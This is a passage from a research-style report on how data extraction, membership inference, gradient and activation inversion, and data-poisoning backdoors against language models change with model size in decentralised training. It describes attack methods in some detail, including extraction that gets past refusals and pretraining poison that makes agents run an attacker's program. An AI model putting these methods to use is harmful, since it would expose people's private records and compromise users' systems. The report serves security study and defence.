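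This comparison is more limited than the Pythia and GPT-Neo experiments because OpenAI has not said how many parameters the three versions have or whether they were trained on the same text. The scores support the direction of the trend, but they cannot be used to estimate a rate to compare with the log-linear rate.

Safeguards can also make a larger model score lower than a smaller one. With the full method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.371 on the public-domain books and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.255. Duarte and colleagues attribute Pro's low score to filters in Google's service, which can block recited text after the model has written it. Refusals can also hide how much text can be extracted. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 96% of the requests that gave only opening words and scored 0.051, but with the full method it scored 0.819, the highest of any model.

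A filter like Google's protects a service, but not weights that someone has downloaded. Refusals still work in a downloaded model, but only if the developer trained the model to refuse during post-training. A freshly pretrained model from an open run has neither protection, so its memorised text is easier to extract than that of a commercial model that has memorised the same amount.

### Material from post-training

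Developers select or write post-training examples themselves, so these can be more valuable than web text. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, tried to recover such examples from OLMo 2 13B, whose developer publishes its training data. They prompted the model with formatting that appears only in post-training, then compared its output with the 939,000 examples from the first stage of its post-training.

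Barbero and colleagues found that the amount of leakage they measured depended on how they compared the texts. When they matched character strings, almost none of 100,000 outputs came close to a training example. They found many more matches when they used a model that scores similarity in meaning. One output reproduced an arithmetic question from the training data with the same numbers, correct answer and working, but different wrong options. It scored 0.70 on string matching, below the usual cut-off of 0.9, and 0.99 on meaning. The researchers estimate that string matching undercounts this kind of leakage at least tenfold.

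Their count depends on a similarity threshold of 0.95, which they set by hand after looking at examples. School arithmetic follows templates, so some outputs could land close to one of 939,000 examples by chance, and the true figure may be lower. Still, another model trained on the extracted material reached a meaningful part of the original's performance.

The attack needs control over how the input is formatted. Commercial services don't normally give users that control, but anyone who runs a downloaded model has it. The experiment used a single model of 13 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether post-training examples leak faster as models grow.

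### Do prefix tests count too much or too little?

Most extraction figures come from giving a model the beginning of a passage and nothing else. In practice, people often put other text before it, such as instructions or a document found by a search tool. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues measured the difference this makes in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (October 2026), using 50,000 random web passages and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a passage as exposed if the model gave its next 32 tokens a probability above about 1 in 9 million. This is a generous definition of leakage, because at that threshold an attacker would need about 6 million attempts for an even chance of success.

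For Meta's Llama 3 8B, 116 passages were exposed when the prompt was 32 tokens long, and 659 when it was 128 tokens long, or 0.2% and 1.3% of the sample. Satvaty and colleagues then put a related document in front of the same prompts. Their overlap figures imply the following changes:

- With 32-token prompts, 28 passages stopped being exposed and 7 new ones appeared, so the total fell to 95.
- With 128-token prompts, 24 passages dropped out and 37 new ones appeared, so the total rose to 672.

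Prefix tests therefore make small errors in both directions. In each case the bare prompt missed 5% to 6% of the passages that at least one of the two prompts exposed. One missed passage was from Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Llama 3 gave the next lines a probability of about 1 in 1.7 billion when prompted with the opening alone. The probability rose to about 1 in 6,700 when the opening came after a retrieved text that began with a forum question about a word for someone who loves silence.

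The chat format made a larger difference. When Satvaty and colleagues formatted the prompt as a conversation, measured memorisation fell substantially in all three models, because the model then had to reply to the passage instead of continuing it. A test run through a chat window can therefore make a model look much safer than it is against someone who has the weights.

Many of the paper's examples are harmless, including a Yellow Pages notice and a web server's error message. All three models are about the same size, so the results cannot show whether context matters more or less as models grow.

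### Was this text in the training data?

In membership inference, the attacker already has a text and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. Learning this can do harm even if the model never reproduces the text. For example, if the training data came from a clinic's patients, confirming that one person's record was included would reveal that they were a patient.

The strongest attacks compare the target model with many reference models of the same design, some trained on data that includes the text and some on data without it. The attacker records how well each model predicts the text, then checks which group the target model resembles. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran this attack on a far larger scale than anyone before them. They trained more than 4,000 models of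 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 reference models per attack.

The table gives their results for models trained for one pass over a dataset sized by the Chinchilla rule, so larger models were trained on more text. The score, AUC, is the probability that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text that was not in the training data. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Parameters | AUC |
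|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack did not consistently work better on larger models, and the largest model was among the least exposed. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly the same result at every size, as Morris and colleagues' formula would also predict. The variation may have more to do with training settings than with size. The 140-million-parameter model scored 0.683 in this series but only 0.573 after one pass through the training data in another experiment. Hayes and colleagues attribute the difference to a different learning rate (how far each step moves the parameters).

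When they instead trained every size on the same 8.3 million texts, the attack identified more members in larger models at every false-alarm rate they examined. So with membership inference, as with extraction, larger models reveal more about a fixed set of text.

Repeating the training data also raised the scores. A 44-million-parameter model scored 0.620 after one pass over its dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, which used the same total number of training tokens. The 140-million-parameter model reached 0.797 after ten passes.

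In this experiment, the texts easiest to identify as training data were not the easiest to extract. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that the attack most confidently labelled as training data for the 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of the labels were correct. They could extract none of those 713 texts with reasonable effort. The most exposed would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extraction. A model can therefore pass an extraction test even though an attacker can identify some of the texts it was trained on.

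The attack also takes a great deal of compute against a large model. The reference models must resemble the target, so attacking Covenant-72B this way would mean repeating its training 128 times, which would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in total. Attacks without reference models need less compute but often do little better than guessing. Under the Chinchilla rule, the compute needed to train each reference model rises with the square of its size, which gives large models some protection that small ones lack.

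Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that such attacks work on language models only when they combine the faint signals from multiple documents. An attacker does better with many texts from the same source, so the risk is greater for a publisher or a prolific blogger than for someone who wrote a single page.

### What published checkpoints add

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether intermediate checkpoints, such as those of Covenant-72B, leak more training data than a finished model, so the evidence is indirect.

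In Hayes and colleagues' 140-million-parameter model, texts seen late in training were easier to identify as training data than texts seen early, which suggests that models partly forget earlier text. The trend was noisy, though, and longer texts were also easier to identify. If the pattern holds for large models, each checkpoint would most expose the text the model saw just before it, and a series of checkpoints would expose more of the data than the final version alone.

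The Pythia results suggest that early versions of a model pose less risk of word-for-word recitation, since they missed many of the sequences that the final version could recite. But the results count only sequences that the final version could recite, so they leave out any passage that an early version could recite and the final one no longer could.

Checkpoints could also reduce the compute needed for membership inference. An attacker can use an earlier checkpoint as the reference model for any text that came later in training, and so doesn't need to train one. If the model's predictions of one text improve between two checkpoints far more than its predictions of similar texts, that text was probably in the data used between them. We don't know how well this works on a model with 70 billion parameters.

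Little can be found this way for Covenant-72B, because its pretraining text came from the public web and the peers had to receive that text to train on it. A stranger who confirms that a public web page was in a web collection learns almost nothing. Public text can still cause harm when a model repeats it, for instance if someone has taken down a page with their address on it and the model still reproduces the address. A decentralised run on private records would carry more risk, and the messages between peers might leak those records before anyone published a model.

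### Could a network train a model that nobody holds?

Instead of open release, Pluralis proposes that peers train and run a model together without any of them ever having all its weights. The main motive is financial, because people who contribute GPUs want a share of the revenue from the finished model, and there will be little revenue if any contributor can copy the model and run it elsewhere. Pluralis' *A Third Path* describes the goal as combining the economic sustainability of closed models with the benefits of open source.

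Pipeline parallelism partly protects the model because each peer holds only one stage, a few consecutive layers. But a patient attacker could leave the network and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) calculate the odds for an attacker who controls 0.1% of the machines in a network with 10 stages, where 10 machines hold a copy of each stage. If the network assigns places at random in every period, the attacker has a more than 99.9% chance of collecting every stage within 1,000 periods.

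Their defence is to keep changing the weights without changing what the model does. Let *V* be the last matrix (a grid of parameters) in one stage and *U* the first matrix in the next. The two stages agree on a random matrix *T* that has an inverse, T⁻¹. Multiplying by *T* and then by T⁻¹ changes nothing, so:

V · U = (V · T) · (T⁻¹ · U)

The first stage replaces *V* with V · T, the next replaces *U* with T⁻¹ · U, and both delete *T*. The model's output stays the same, but the activations passed between the stages change form. The network repeats this at regular intervals. A stage copied one day will not work with a neighbour copied the next, because the attacker lacks the random matrices applied in between.

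In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each stage depends on the matrices at both of its ends. An attacker then needs every stage within three consecutive periods. If *a* is the attacker's share of the machines, *R* the number of copies of each stage, *S* the number of stages and *T* now the number of periods, the probability of success is approximately:

(T − 2) × (3aR)^S

In the example above, the attack's chance of success falls from near certainty to less than one in a trillion, but this result is sensitive to the assumptions. If the attacker controls 1% of the machines and each stage has 30 copies, both within the ranges that Long and colleagues consider realistic, their exact formula gives a 99.6% chance of success after 1,000 periods. That is a little over eight hours at the 30-second interval they use for a model in service. They propose extra rules that would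 make the attack harder than the formula implies, such as making newcomers wait two periods and keeping each machine at the same stage.

If peers keep the same modest computers, a larger model is harder to attack this way, because it needs more stages and the attacker must occupy all of them at once. With 40 stages instead of 10 and everything else as in the unfavourable case, the probability of doing so falls from 99.6% to about one in a million.

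An attacker could also collect mismatched stages and retrain them until they fit. Long and colleagues simulated this with Llama 3.2 1B by scrambling the boundary between every pair of layers. The stitched model predicted text about as badly as one with random parameters. Retraining it to a set quality took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach that quality from scratch. This is strong evidence for a model with one layer per stage, but a real stage would hold several layers that still fit one another. The attacker would then have fewer joins to repair and could save more computation. The 60% figure is also untested for models much bigger than 1 billion parameters.

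The method added only 1.6% to the training time of a small GPT-2 model when it changed the weights every 100 training steps. However, all the experiments ran on single machines, and the security argument depends on no one party controlling a large share of the network. Pluralis itself supplied most of the computing power in its 8-billion-parameter run. In a network like that, the operator could assemble the whole model without an attack.

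Hiding the weights would not stop the model from reproducing its training data either, because customers would still send it queries, and the experiments on GPT-4.1 and Claude show that queries are enough to extract data. The network could limit the number of queries or filter the answers, as a company does. But hiding the weights would also take away the access that researchers need to measure leakage thoroughly. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect the weights or disable the model.

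## Do the messages exchanged in training reveal more when the model is larger?

Peers compute the messages they exchange during training directly from the training text, so an attacker who reads them can also recover text that the model hasn't memorised. Under data parallelism the messages are gradients, or the pseudo-gradients that replace them, and under pipeline parallelism they are mostly activations. An attacker can recover more text from one gradient when the model is larger, but in the largest open run peers computed each message from far more text than an attacker could recover this way. With activations, most of the added danger comes from splitting the model across more peers, because each extra peer is another stranger who may be able to turn the activations it receives back into text.

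Most research on gradients comes from federated learning, in which hospitals, companies or phones keep their own data, train a shared model on it and send only their updates to a central server. Researchers usually assume an honest-but-curious attacker, who follows the rules but keeps every update and tries to work out the text used to compute it. In federated learning, only the server is well placed to do this, but in the training of Covenant-72B every peer was, because each could read the others' uploads and held the full model, which the attacks on gradients require.

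### Why a gradient gives away its inputs

Most of a language model's parameters sit in linear layers, which multiply their input by a grid of parameters, *W*. For token number *i*, the input is a row of *d* numbers, xᵢ, and the output is yᵢ = xᵢW. The number *d* is the model's width. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to yᵢ. If a batch has *n* tokens, the gradient of *W* is

x₁ᵀg₁ + x₂ᵀg₂ + … + xₙᵀgₙ

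where the raised T turns a row into a column. Each product is a grid whose columns are all multiples of one token's input. Adding the products mixes the tokens together, but every column of the sum is still a combination of the inputs x₁ to xₙ.

For example, if a layer is three numbers wide and the batch has two tokens, each input is a point in three-dimensional space, and every column of the gradient lies in the plane through the two inputs and the origin. An unrelated input would almost certainly fall outside that plane, so an attacker can look up the input for any token in the vocabulary and check whether it lies in the plane. With three tokens in the batch, the columns span the whole space and every candidate passes. At any width, the test works only while the number of tokens in the batch is smaller than the layer's width.

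*DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) turns this test into an attack on whole batches of text. The attacker knows the model, including the table that converts each token into its input for the first layer, so can test every token in the vocabulary. One example used GPT-2, which has a width of 768, and a batch of 32 sentences totalling 391 tokens. The first-layer test cut about 50,000 possible opening tokens to fewer than 300, and repeating it on the second layer left only the 32 correct ones.

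The second layer also lets DAGER put the tokens in order. A token's input to that layer depends on the tokens before it, so the attacker can extend each sentence one token at a time and discard every extension that fails the test. This is easy for models in which each position depends only on earlier tokens, as in chat models, but much harder when it also depends on later ones.

### How much a wider model adds

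Petrov and colleagues compared GPT-2 with LLaMA-2 7B, which is 4,096 wide, on short film reviews. These are the percentages of tokens they recovered, by the ROUGE-1 measure, which counts matching tokens regardless of order:

| Reviews in the batch | GPT-2 (width 768) | LLaMA-2 7B (width 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The attack failed on GPT-2 once the reviews held about as many tokens as the model is wide, while the batch of 128 reviews still fitted within LLaMA-2's width of 4,096. The attack recovered 44% of the tokens from the large version of GPT-2, which is wider than the basic one, at 64 reviews and none at 128. Training the basic version for two extra rounds made little difference. Petrov and colleagues concluded that the privacy risk would grow over time as models get wider.

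Width, however, grows much more slowly than the number of parameters. If the number of layers stays the same, doubling the width roughly quadruples the parameters, and developers usually add layers as well. Covenant-72B has about ten times as many parameters as LLaMA-2 7B but is only twice as wide, so the test can handle only twice as many tokens.

Petrov and colleagues also tested DAGER on LLaMA-3 70B and recovered over 99% of the tokens, but from one short text at a time. This confirms that the method runs on a model about the size of Covenant-72B, but doesn't show how well it would work on large batches at that size.

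### Attacks on longer texts and larger batches

The width limit applies to this particular test, and later attacks also use other information. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) begins with a similar test to narrow down the possible tokens. It then assembles candidate sentences, using a language model to favour those that read like normal text. Finally, it computes the gradient that each candidate would have produced and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one.

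On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, SOMP scored 76 out of 100 and DAGER 32 on batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens. The main text labels these scores ROUGE-L, but the appendix labels nearly the same figures for smaller batches ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. DAGER did very well on a single long review, so its difficulty with the batches came from mixing many texts rather than from length.

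Li and Li report that SOMP still recovered meaningful text from 128 reviews on GPT-J, which has a width of 4,096. Those reviews could hold up to 65,536 tokens, or 16 times the width, though the actual total was probably lower because many reviews are shorter than the maximum. Even so, width doesn't set a hard limit on what an attacker can learn.

*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that DAGER's pass-or-fail test depends on nearly exact numbers. In the paper's experiments, DAGER recovered nothing from gradients of Google's Gemma 3 4B that had been rounded to a common 16-bit format. TIGER instead searches for inputs that lie as close as possible to the space the gradient defines, and rounding lowered its score only from 99.1 to 94.5. The DAGER paper reported near-perfect scores on 16-bit LLaMA-3 models, so the method's failure on Gemma may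 depend on the number format or on the cut-offs chosen for the test.

Kalikman and colleagues tested TIGER on Gemma with at most 128 tokens at once, far below the model's width, and they expect the signal to fade as the number of tokens approaches that width.

Many organisations adapt a model by training small added grids of parameters, called adapters, and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In the most common method, LoRA, the adapter passes each input through a narrow bottleneck whose width the developer chooses. Petrov and colleagues showed that DAGER's limit is then the width of the bottleneck, not that of the model. A model ten times larger with the same bottleneck would therefore have the same limit. With a bottleneck of 256, they recovered about 95% of the tokens from batches of four short reviews on LLaMA-3.1 8B.

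*Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier attacks mostly targeted training that updates all of a model's parameters, which few federated projects do because of the resources it takes. Researchers have started to study attacks on adapter training as well. The attack in *MineGrad* (2026) recovered 98% to 100% of the tokens from batches of 8 texts, depending on the dataset, and 42% to 52% from batches of 64. *FedSpy-LLM* (2026) reports that its attack also outperformed earlier ones on several kinds of adapter.

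In all these studies, adding text to the batch made recovery harder. The batches ranged from one text to 128, which is realistic for a firm adapting a model to its own documents, but pretraining runs use far more.

### What one Covenant-72B upload contains

Covenant-72B is 8,192 wide. The width test therefore needs a message computed on fewer than 8,192 tokens, which is less than four of the run's 2,048-token sequences. The actual amounts were:

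- One local step covered 192 × 2,048 = 393,216 tokens, or 48 times the width.
- A round of 30 steps covered 11,796,480 tokens, or 1,440 times the width.

Repeated tokens lower the first figure somewhat. In the first layer of a model like this one, a token has the same input each time it appears, so only distinct tokens count. But nearly 400,000 tokens of mixed web text would almost certainly include more than 8,192 distinct ones. In deeper layers, even repeated tokens have different inputs because the text around them differs.

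Making the model bigger would not make the test work on such a run. For the width to exceed the number of tokens in a single step, a model with the same number of layers would need to be 48 times wider than Covenant-72B. It would then have roughly 48² = 2,304 times as many parameters, or about 170 trillion instead of 72.7 billion. A peer that trained on very small batches would be exposed at today's model sizes, but a data-parallel run has little reason to use such small batches.

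The messages also differ from the gradients in these experiments. DAGER can handle an update that combines several steps. Petrov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 and recovered 95% of the tokens, but their simulated participant went through the same 16 reviews ten times, so the number of different tokens never grew. Their derivation also assumes that each step subtracts the plain gradient. Covenant's peers processed millions of tokens in each round and used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the update for each parameter separately. This rescaling breaks the sum of products on which the width test depends.

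Compression is another obstacle. Each upload kept only 1.6% of the numbers, and because peers carried the remainder into later uploads, each message mixed traces of text from several rounds. Li and Li warn that compressed gradients could make their method discard the right tokens early, and Kalikman and colleagues did not test compression.

None of this proves that the text is unrecoverable. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (Dai, Lu and Zhou, 2025) cites a 2023 attack by Wu and colleagues that got past gradient compression. An upload is also easily large enough to hold the text behind it. Covenant's vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, so identifying one takes about 18 bits, and the tokens of a whole round would fit into 27 megabytes. The compressed upload was about 2 gigabytes, some 75 times as large. The text is protected by the difficulty of separating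 nearly 12 million tokens that the peer has added together.

An update can reveal something about the text it was trained on even if no sentence can be recovered from it. Covenant's validator checked whether each update improved the model more on the peer's assigned text than on other text, and lowered the peer's score if it didn't. This check can work only if an update retains some trace of its training data after 30 steps and heavy compression. Lidin and colleagues don't report how often the check was right. If it works, an attacker with two candidate collections of text could sometimes tell which one a peer had used.

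### Activations keep every token separate

Peers must split a model that is too large for any one of them to hold. At 16 bytes of training memory per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 112 gigabytes, which would fit on five 24-gigabyte gaming cards. Covenant-72B would need nearly fifty of these cards, so its activations would pass through machines belonging to about ten times as many owners.

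Large batches help protect gradients but not activations. A gradient sums the effects of all the tokens in a batch, whereas a stage receives a separate row of numbers for each token. In a model 8,192 wide, using 16-bit numbers, each row is 16 kilobytes. A batch of 192 sequences gives the attacker more text to decode but doesn't make any one sequence harder to decode.

Whoever runs the first or last stage of the pipeline has access to the training text, because the first stage converts its tokens into numbers and the last compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. Anyone who wants to keep the text from strangers therefore has to run both stages and let strangers run only the middle ones.

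Dai and colleagues tested whether a stranger running a middle stage of the model can recover the private training text, using a method they called activation inversion. They assumed that the victim fine-tunes a public model on private data, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set. The attacker runs its stage correctly and changes nothing, so the training shows no sign of the attack. The attacker knows its own layers and what passes through them, but cannot see the private data or the other stages.

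The attack relies on the fact that fine-tuning changes a model only slightly. Dai and colleagues ran the same text through the public model and the fine-tuned one and compared the activations by cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the early layers the similarity was close to 100%, and in the later ones it stayed above 50%. An attacker can therefore use the public model as a stand-in for the stages it can't see:

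1. It runs public text through the public model, up to the layer just before its own stage, and records the activations. The result is a shadow dataset, in which each activation comes with the text that produced it.
2. It trains a second model, the attack model, to work backwards from activations to text.
3. It gives the attack model the activations that arrive during the victim's training.

Dai and colleagues split the victim's model into six stages and treated the third as the attacker, so a third of the layers lay between the text and the attacker. The shadow data came from Wikipedia. The victims were GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, Bloom, with 7.1 billion, and Llama 3, with 8 billion. They trained each model for five passes over its private data so that its activations would drift as far as possible from the public model's. The private data were scientific papers, two collections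 of general text, and a set of invented people with names, addresses and account numbers. The experiments used a laboratory pipeline rather than a live network of strangers, but the attacker saw the same kind of message that a real peer would.

On the papers and general text, the reconstructions scored between 0.88 and 0.98 on ROUGE-L. For personal details, Dai and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a success only if every letter and digit was correct and in order. They compared the attack with two ways of prompting the fully trained model for the same details. The table shows some of the success rates, including those of the better prompting method for emails.

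| Detail recovered exactly | GPT2-XL | Bloom 7.1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthday | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Street address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| UUID (a 32-character random code) | 17% | 4% | 10% |
| Email address, by prompting the trained model | 4% | 18% | 0% |

Prompting recovered almost no phone numbers from any of the three models. So with the same data and models, a peer who observed the training learned far more than an outsider who prompted the trained model. The peer's attack worked best on short, regular items and worst on long, random ones. When it failed to recover a long code exactly, it usually got most of the characters right.

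### Does the activation attack get stronger with size?

Dai and colleagues concluded that the attack works equally well at every size. They tested GPT-2 at 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and Bloom at 560 million, 1.7 billion and 7.1 billion. On the invented people, the ROUGE-L scores from the smallest model to the largest were 0.80, 0.81 and 0.85 for GPT-2 and 0.76, 0.80 and 0.81 for Bloom.

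The results suggest that messages reveal slightly more when the model is larger. For GPT-2, the score rose with each increase in size on all four datasets, but never by more than 0.04 per step. For Bloom, it rose from the smallest model to the middle one and then levelled off. The type of text made more difference than size. The largest Bloom model scored 0.98 on one of the general collections and 0.81 on personal details. Size also did not predict the results across model families, since GPT2-XL, the smallest of the three main models, leaked the most UUIDs. The study included no model above 8 billion parameters, so applying the result to one of 70 billion takes some guesswork.

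The position of the cut has a clearer effect. Dai and colleagues found that reconstructions got worse as they moved the attacker towards the end of the model, because fine-tuning changes the later layers more. The reconstructed text became less fluent but still revealed part of the original.

Model size matters here because a larger model must be split into more pieces to fit on computers of the same size. In a six-stage pipeline of equal parts, the first stranger receives activations that have passed through a sixth of the layers. If nearly fifty gaming cards share Covenant-72B's 80 layers, that stranger receives them after only one or two layers, where the fine-tuned model's activations are almost identical to the public one's. More strangers also handle each text. As an invented example, suppose that 1% of peers are dishonest and the network assigns places at random. The chance that at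 least one dishonest peer sees a text is then about 5% with five strangers, 32% with 39 and 72% with 127.

The attack has two requirements that may not be met. The first is a public model close to the victim's. A network that pretrains a model from random weights has no such model, so the results don't carry over directly. If a pipeline run published intermediate versions of its model, as Covenant did, an attacker could use those instead, although nobody seems to have tested how well this would work.

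The attacker also needs an attack model of the same design as the victim's. When Dai and colleagues attacked Bloom's personal data with an attack model built like Mistral, the perplexity of the output rose from about 17 to over 7,000. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the correct text, and at that level the output is useless. This requirement offers little protection, because a peer can usually tell what kind of model it is training from the layers it has to run.

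### Public web pages and private records

The harm from either leak depends on whose text it exposes. Covenant-72B's peers trained on public web pages, so a peer who inverted another's upload would recover only text it could have downloaded. For a run like that, the messages are a minor concern compared with the text the finished model can reproduce.

With private data, however, the larger model can leak more. Kalikman and colleagues name medicine, law and finance as fields in which organisations want to train together without sharing their records. Such projects often fine-tune on modest amounts of text, which is where gradient inversion works best. If a clinic sends a gradient computed on 12 patient notes of 250 tokens each, the total of 3,000 tokens is about four times GPT-2's width, and the width test fails. On a model 4,096 wide, the same notes fit under the limit, and an attacker could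 probably read most of them.

The clinic could use larger batches, add noise, or use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates in a sum. Larger batches have little downside if the clinic has enough notes and hardware. But as models grow, their gradients become easier to read and the whole model becomes harder for the clinic to hold. If the clinic turns to a pipeline instead, it sends strangers a separate row of numbers for every token in its notes, and no batch size will hide those rows.

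## Does poisoning the training data get easier as the model grows?

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in the training data so that a model learns something its developers did not intend. The usual aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Anyone who writes for the web can attempt this. In the largest experiments so far, planting a simple backdoor took about as many poisoned documents for a model of 13 billion parameters as for one of 600 million. Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more likely to keep the backdoor through post-training.

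### A share of the data or a number of documents?

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data. Yiming Zhang and colleagues, for instance, showed in 2024 that poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text could plant several kinds of backdoor. If an attacker needs a fixed share, larger models are harder to poison because they train on more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a model with 13 billion parameters trains on 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of that is 260 million tokens, about as much text as 2,000 novels.

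Zhang's group trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so the same share of poisoned documents always meant the same number of them. To find out whether the share or the number matters, someone has to add clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents constant. The result was hard to predict, because extra clean text could dilute the poison, but larger models also learn more from each example.

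In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. With three runs of every combination, they trained 72 models in total.

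The harmless test backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after seeing the trigger. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. Researchers can measure this backdoor during pretraining, but a backdoor that makes a model obey dangerous requests only shows once post-training has taught the model to refuse them.

Souly and colleagues had the models continue 300 openings of ordinary text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They count an increase above 50 as noticeably garbled text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. Models of different sizes also picked up the backdoor at similar points in training, after seeing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

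The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need to poison a fixed share of the training data, but not that the required number of documents is exactly constant. The threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so it could have grown up to 2.5-fold while the clean text grew nearly 22-fold. At most, then, the threshold grew as roughly the 0.3 power of the amount of text. If that rate held up to Covenant-72B's 1.1 trillion tokens, the attacker would need fewer than 400 documents.

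### How small a share 250 documents make

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many such documents an attacker would need if the old assumption of 0.1% were right.

| Model | Training tokens | 420,000 tokens as a share | Documents needed at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
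| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | 0.00004% | 655,000 |

The last row is an extrapolation, because Covenant-72B is more than five times larger than any model in the experiment and nobody has published a test of this kind on a model that large.

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because a larger training set gives attackers more places to insert text while the number of documents they need barely changes. A training set twenty times bigger draws on more pages that strangers can edit, but the poisoned documents are no easier to write or to get past a filter.

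The result resembles the findings on memorisation, where the number of copies of a passage largely determined whether a model could recite it. A plausible reason in both cases is that training on other text does little to undo what the model has learned. Ordinary web pages almost never contain the trigger, so training on them would probably do little to change how the model responds to it.

### When the number is not the whole story

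Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

Packing many poisoned examples into one batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data, and a packed batch uses up many examples in one step.

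Planted behaviour also fades slowly when training continues on clean text alone. The researchers tested this for at least 1,700 steps and found that the speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them. Poison scattered evenly through a run keeps refreshing the behaviour until the end, so the behaviour has little time to fade. Covenant-72B's training finished with a brief phase on selected material, and such a phase could weaken a backdoor, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

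The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of clean and poisoned examples so that it would comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success rate. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

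### Do larger models keep a backdoor through post-training?

Most people use a model only after post-training, so a backdoor that disappears at that stage does them no harm. The backdoors Souly and colleagues planted in pretraining did not survive the post-training they tried. Yiming Zhang's group found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived, but those that make it obey harmful requests mostly did not. Evan Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found that larger models kept backdoors better, but they planted the backdoors by fine-tuning rather than in pretraining.

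The strongest evidence that size helps the attacker comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They studied agents, models that run commands on a user's computer, and tried to make them download and run an attacker's program. The models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and all trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Hu and colleagues then gave each model clean post-training with worked examples, preference training and rewards for completing tasks.

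Their most effective trigger was an ordinary file path containing a particular company's name, which a user might type without the attacker's involvement. They counted a request as a successful attack if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. The table gives the results after all post-training, averaged over three runs.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Success within 32 attempts | Range over three runs | Success per attempt |
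|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 167 | 13.1% | 0.5% to 30.6% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 59 | 51.9% | 24.4% to 83.5% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 25 | 92.7% | 87.9% to 96.7% | 50.9% |

Results for the two smaller models varied so much between runs that their ranges overlap, but the attack succeeded more often in every run of the 4-billion-parameter model than in any run of the smaller two. Its success rate also rose with size, from 2.1% to 4.0% to 10.5%, when the trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it.

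The form of the poison mattered at least as much as the model's size. The results above come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. When Hu and colleagues instead wrote imitation chat transcripts in which an assistant gave the command, the success rate with the file-path trigger never exceeded 3.2% after the full post-training, even at 4 billion parameters.

### A smaller dose of the same poison

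These models were trained on far more poison than Souly's were. By Hu and colleagues' document counts, 0.1% of the text was about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each, which is 2,000 times as many documents as Souly's 250 and about 240 times as many tokens.

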